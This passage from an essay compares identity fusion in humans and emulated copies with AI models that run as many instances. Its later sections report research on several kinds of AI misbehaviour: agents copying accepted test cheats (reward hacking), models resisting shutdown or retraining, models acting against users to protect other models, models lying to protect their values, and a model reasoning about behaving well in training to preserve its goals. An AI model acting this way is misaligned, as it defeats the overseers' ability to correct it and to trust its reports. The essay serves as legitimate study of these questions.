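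Real scandals seem to weaken fusion without ending it. Vázquez, Gómez and Swann (2017) studied responses to three damaging events, including a corruption scandal in the Spanish royal family. According to Varmann and colleagues' summary, average fusion with the country fell, but only because people thought less of the country as a whole. They felt as close as ever to their fellow citizens. Those who had been the most fused before tended to remain the most fused afterwards, and they were still willing to fight and die. Similarly, a copy who learned that her clan had forged documents for years might think less of the clan but stay devoted to her fellow copies.

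Employers could benefit from this kind of loyalty. In *Relationships and identity fusion*, Krishna (2023) studied whether it might protect a company when outsiders accuse it of misconduct. Loyalty to an organisation often calls for conformity and solidarity, as Uchenna (2025) notes in a thesis on whether such loyalty discourages employees from reporting what they see.

One experiment that measured what people did points the other way. Buhrmester (2013), in *Understanding the Cognitive and Affective Underpinnings of Whistleblowing*, staged a case of cheating at the University of Texas. Students took a very hard quiz on the university's history, with an hour of course credit for the best score. The experimenter left the room but left the answer key behind. An actor posing as a student then rolled his chair over to the key and replaced his answers with the correct ones. The experimenter later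 spoke to each student alone, which gave them a chance to mention the cheating.

Of the 92 students, 41 reported the cheat. Before the quiz, Buhrmester had measured how fused the students were with the university. Among the most fused third, 70% reported the cheat, compared with 36% of the middle third and 26% of the least fused. The experimenter then asked those who had reported it to fill in a formal misconduct form, and among them 78% of the most fused did so, compared with 25% of the least fused. Ordinary identification with the university didn't make students more likely to report the cheat. The fused students were angrier about what they had seen and more often said it was their responsibility to report it.

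In an earlier survey by Buhrmester of 295 working Americans, those who were more fused with their employer were somewhat more likely to say that they had blown the whistle there. But fusion had no significant link with choosing the boldest response in three imaginary cases. This is a hint that hypothetical questions may miss the link between fusion and whistleblowing, since almost everyone knows what they are supposed to answer.

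The Polish and Texan results on whether fused people conceal or report wrongdoing are compatible, because the wrongs were different. The Poles were thinking about wrongs done by their country, while the cheat in the Texan study was one student who was stealing a prize from the others and damaging the university's study. Reporting him was an act of loyalty to the group, much like the policing in a beehive.

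A better test would change who gains, for example by asking students to inflate the quiz scores so that the university would rise in a national ranking. The fused students might then be the least likely to complain, or they might be the angriest because somebody was disgracing a place they loved. Nobody seems to have run this version, which is the one that resembles the fourth copy's position.

Most people also belong to several groups at once. According to a Carnegie Mellon University summary of research on nearly 3,000 American federal employees who knew of a colleague's wrongdoing, work teams and other small groups also affect what employees decide to do. A copy belongs to a clan, a firm and the ten copies who started work that morning, and reporting a forgery could help one of these groups and hurt another.

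### Three lawyers with the same order

Suppose three firms each run copies of a different lawyer: Ines, Ruth or Vera. At two o'clock, each firm tells one short-lived copy to backdate a document. All three copies are equally calm about being deleted at six. Ines feels at one with her copies, Ruth with her firm, and Vera with the principle that a lawyer doesn't falsify evidence.

Ines would ask how the forgery might affect the clan and leave the pensioners out of the calculation. Suppose complying would bring the clan new work worth 10 and a scandal would cost it 1,000. She should then refuse if the chance of being caught is above 1% and comply if it is below. If she learned that another copy had forged a document to earn a private favour, she would probably report it, as the fused students did. If the whole clan had been doing it for years, she might persuade herself it was normal.

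Of the copies, Ruth fits Haslam and Reicher's account best. She would probably do it if the firm convinced her that its future depended on the client. But she might also be the first to go over her manager's head if she thought he was putting the firm at risk to save his own bonus. She would suit an owner who wants honest reports about middle managers but no questions about the owner.

Vera has the best reason to refuse, and the surveys suggest that people like her are at least as willing to make sacrifices as those devoted to a group, but none of the surveys tested how people respond to a wrongful order. Her refusal also depends on her principle. If she were fused with the idea that a lawyer must do everything possible for a client, she might backdate the document and be proud of it. Her clan would consist entirely of Veras, all with the same sacred value and the same reasons to trust one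 another. In Morocco, that combination went with the greatest willingness to sacrifice. Such a clan could be very hard to corrupt, but it would be just as hard to stop if its principle were bad.

The firms could use staged orders to tell these lawyers apart, which they couldn't do by watching them at six o'clock, since all three go without resisting. An order that helps the firm at the clan's expense should make Ines balk, but Ruth should be willing to follow it. An order to cheat a stranger, when this helps both the firm and the clan at no risk, should trouble only Vera.

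## AI systems that run as many copies

Companies that run AI models can already give one staged order to thousands of copies and watch how they respond, which is the test the three law firms would need to tell Ines, Ruth and Vera apart. A large language model is a file of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training. The company loads the same weights onto many machines and starts a fresh copy for each conversation or task, and the copy ends when the task does.

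These models offer a partial test of the superorganism argument. In his Oxford talk, Shulman said that close coordination within a superorganism could raise the risk that software overrides human values but could also help solve global coordination problems.

When the lawyer's short-lived copies end, a continuing copy goes home with most of the same memories, but a model usually has no continuing copy. Every conversation starts from the same weights and leaves them unchanged, unless the developer later trains on it.

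### Which part is the AI?

When an emulated lawyer says "I", she might mean this copy or her whole clan. An AI's "I" could refer to several more things, and *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) surveys what philosophers have proposed. Chalmers rejects the model itself as a candidate, because it is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation and behaves too differently in different settings to have one character. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because a company may process the first message of a conversation in New York, the next in Texas and the third in California, while a single chip works on many conversations at once.

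Beckmann and Butlin think a stronger candidate is one model running through one conversation, whichever machines it runs on. Chalmers prefers the whole thread of a conversation, even if the company switches to another model halfway through. Jonathan Birch doubts that anything lasts from one step of processing to the next, since little connects the steps apart from the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also carries forward much of its earlier processing. Llama 3 70B, a small model by current standards, has 80 layers, each with 8 channels that carry information from every earlier token (a word or part of a word). By the 101st token, the model is drawing on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 streams of information. If they are right, a conversation has something like Parfit's psychological connectedness, which is broken when the conversation ends.

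Most users would probably say they are talking to a character, such as Claude, that they meet across conversations. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, compares recognising such a character to recognising a guitarist's style in an unfamiliar solo. Somebody else can imitate the style, and the guitarist can play differently, so recognising a character doesn't establish who or what is displaying it. Jan Kulveit's essay *The Pando Problem* uses the example of a grove in Utah where about 47,000 genetically identical aspens grow from one root system. Cutting down one trunk leaves the others standing, but the grove is also a single organism.

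In *The Artificial Self*, Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues (2026) argue that an AI's self-preservation depends on what it considers to be itself. Extending their examples gives a list of what each kind of AI might resist or accept.

| The AI identifies with | What it might resist | What it might accept |
|---|---|---|
| This conversation | The end of the conversation | New weights for later conversations |
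| The weights | Retraining or deletion of the weights | The end of any one conversation |
| All running copies | A shutdown of all of them | The sacrifice of some copies for the rest |
| The character | Training that changes the character | A move to different weights |
| The family of models | The end of the whole line | Replacement by a newer version |

An AI would resemble a member of Shulman's superorganism only if it identified with all its running copies. An AI that identified with its weights instead could be just as calm about a conversation ending, but an operator could still threaten it with retraining.

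### Identity by instruction

Douglas and colleagues found that telling a model to draw the boundary of its self differently can change its behaviour as much as giving it different goals. This is more direct evidence that the boundary affects behaviour than any study of twins or soldiers can provide. But it doesn't show that a wider boundary makes a model behave better. Some of the most hostile behaviour in earlier tests came after researchers told models that a successor would replace their weights. Douglas and colleagues note that a model identifying with its whole family could see the same news as something like growing older. An operator might therefore get a model to accept replacement just by describing the replacement differently.

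An emulation would be harder than an AI model to persuade that it is all of its copies. An operator can give a model an identity by writing a paragraph at the start of a conversation, but the lawyer would wake up remembering a childhood in one body, so she could disagree if the firm told her she was really the whole clan.

Models do have leanings of their own, however. Douglas and colleagues gave 13 models a description of what they were and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, switching to each of several others. The descriptions were similar in length and style, and the models saw them in random order without their names. When they started with only a bare statement that they were an AI assistant, 11 of the 13 models gave their highest average rating to the description of themselves as a character. Models that started with a fuller description made it their first choice in 75% to 96% of trials,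 depending on the description, while those that started with the bare statement preferred to switch in 84%.

The models seem to have responded to what the descriptions meant. In a related test of 15 models, a description based on the weights scored +0.59 on a scale from −2 to +2. The same description in completely different words scored +0.58, and a version with contradictions added scored −1.72.

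The models disagreed most about identifying with all running copies. GPT-4o gave this identity a fairly favourable 3.4 out of 5 when it started from the bare statement. It was never GPT-5.2's first choice, even when the instructions had just described GPT-5.2 as all its running copies. The researchers suspect that OpenAI's training against personas that spread between conversations also made the later model less inclined to identify with a collective self. If so, developers can unintentionally train a model not to identify with all its copies, and could presumably train one to do so.

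These ratings are weak evidence of what an untrained mind would prefer, because developers teach models how to talk about themselves, including when to sound uncertain. The newest models in the experiment date from early 2026. The experiment also didn't test whether a model would give anything up for its copies. The Tibetan monastics had also learned to describe the self in a particular way, but this didn't make them less afraid of losing it.

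### Refusing somebody who can start again

A user who doesn't like a model's answer can often go back to an earlier message and try something else. Douglas and colleagues argue that this makes it risky for the model to explain a refusal. If it reveals what made it suspicious, the user can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try again without the clue, and the model won't remember the first attempt. They conclude that such an AI should reveal little and rely more on fixed policies than on arguing each case.

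The lawyer's firm can rewind her in the same way. Suppose the fourth copy refuses to backdate the document and explains that the list of pensioners at the back revealed the client's fraud. The firm can leave out the list next time. She would protect later copies better by refusing without giving a reason, but then she couldn't persuade an honest manager who hadn't noticed the fraud.

Operators can reduce this problem. Douglas and colleagues suggest giving a model strong evidence that nobody will rewind a negotiation, so that it risks less by being open. They also mention letting a model report an interaction to the company that provides the model.

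### Whether copies favour one another

Identical copies agree easily but have trouble dividing up work. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested pairs of copies in simple games without letting them communicate. They tended to do well when both gained by making the same choice, and badly when they had to choose differently, because both reasoned their way to the same option. Models that did well in pairs didn't reliably do well in larger teams. If ten such copies had to decide which of them should end early, all ten might volunteer or none might. Showing each copy a different number on its screen would solve this, as it does for the translator's copies.

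Telling a model that the other player is a copy doesn't reliably make it more cooperative. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) reports that telling models they were playing against themselves raised cooperation in some cases and lowered it in others. When the researchers asked the models to explain their reasoning, they seldom mentioned playing against themselves.

There is better evidence that models favour their own family when other families are present. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes groups of 9 to 25 agents, drawn from up to five model families, working on tasks in which everyone gained from cooperation. When the agents could see each other's model family, they preferred to deal with their own, although nothing in the task rewarded this. The groups' success rate fell from 96% to 81%, and they used 55% more text on average to reach a decision.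 Hiding the family labels prevented the agents from splitting along family lines.

This could cause trouble for the mixed inspection teams that Shulman proposed, which rely on copies from rival states working together. Some distrust would be useful, since the members are supposed to check on one another, but a team whose members dealt only with their own side would be a poor safeguard.

### How cheating spreads

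*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested a situation similar to the order to backdate a document. AI agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so honest code would always fail it. Their instructions were not to cheat, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. Most of the 17 experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, so the teammates were copies of one another, though they don't seem to have been told this.

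Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, they could read a file of teammates' earlier code submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

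Loyalty between copies probably doesn't explain why the agents copied the accepted cheat. All 84 agents copied it when the file presented it as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 did when the file presented it as their own earlier attempt. The earlier acceptance seems to matter more, because many agents wrote that it made the approach acceptable. The file also showed them how to cheat. After an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated.

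Testing one copy at a time could therefore badly mislead operators. A parliament choosing a saved state for its police might find that single copies nearly always refuse unlawful orders. But it would also have to test copies in groups where one officer has already obeyed such an order and been praised for it.

A single honest agent could make a large difference by speaking early. When the file contained one cheat that nobody had yet accepted or rejected, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one warning in the team's chat, 12 did, and after two warnings, 2 did. Warnings had much less effect once the system had accepted the cheat, and in one experiment 82% of agents still cheated after reading a warning. Similarly, the fourth copy would help the others most if she could warn them before the firm rewarded somebody for forging a document.

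Restarting the agents removed most of the bad influence. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes from the first, the rates were 39% and 32%. This supports Shulman's idea that deleting copies early could keep a group's values from drifting, at least if the copies pass little on to their successors.

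Training can also produce a model that resists. Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the version and the task. A clan of Veras could therefore all refuse together, but an operator would have to check this in many different situations.

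### Protecting other models and later copies

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that all eight models tested acted against their users' wishes to protect another model. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggest that the models may be reproducing a human instinct to protect others, learned from human writing, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Neither explanation requires a model to see the other as itself.

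Models have no evolved fear of death. If one resists shutdown, it may be following patterns in what people have written about dying, or about AI. Douglas and colleagues describe an experiment that appeared to show models lying to protect their values. Transcripts of it later ended up in the training data for newer models, and early versions of those models mentioned details of the fictional scenario and adopted some of the unwanted values. An emulation would have the evolved fear, whatever it had read. A model's calm at the end of a conversation, or its resistance to shutdown, is therefore poor evidence of how an emulated person would react.

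The closest thing to a model acting for its own later copies comes from the safety organisation Apollo Research. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, read transcripts of routine tests of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. In some, the model reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions might shape future models. For example, it reasoned that if it misbehaved now, training could reinforce the behaviour. It also reasoned about what sort of agent it wanted to be in future situations.

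In these cases, the model seemed to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training so that its goals survived, and then act on them afterwards. Højmark and Newman saw this habit only occasionally, and think it most likely grew out of the model's reasoning, during training, about how to get a high score. A model could have learned to reason this way simply because training rewarded it, without any concern for other copies.

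An emulation who did care about later copies would face a harder choice if the firm could train her as well as restart her. Suppose the fourth copy knows that the firm will adjust the lawyer's saved state according to what she does at two o'clock. If she backdates the document, the adjustment may make later copies more willing to forge. If she refuses, the firm may try to train her scruples out of them. She might forge this one document to hide those scruples from the firm and preserve them for a more important refusal. That policy would be dangerous, because every later copy could reason the same way, and perhaps none would ever refuse.

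### Punishing a copy that no longer exists

Legal punishment would do little to deter an AI copy that runs for only an hour. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder who lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself and brings in other companies' models, and one of these agents connects to a defence contractor's network without permission. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist and none of the rest accepts responsibility. Punishing a different agent would not deter the one that made the connection.

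Arbel and colleagues propose companies that people own but AIs run. Each company would hold its own money and computing power, and would lose some of these resources if its agents broke the law. AIs that needed the resources for their goals would have a reason to share control only with AIs with the same goals, and to monitor any copies they started. Companies that did this badly would eventually run out of money.

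Such a company would look much like Hanson's version of a copy clan, held together by property and supervision. But the threat of a fine would work only on agents that wanted something beyond their task. A copy that cared about nothing after six o'clock would have no reason to protect the company's money, so the others would have to watch it until it finished.
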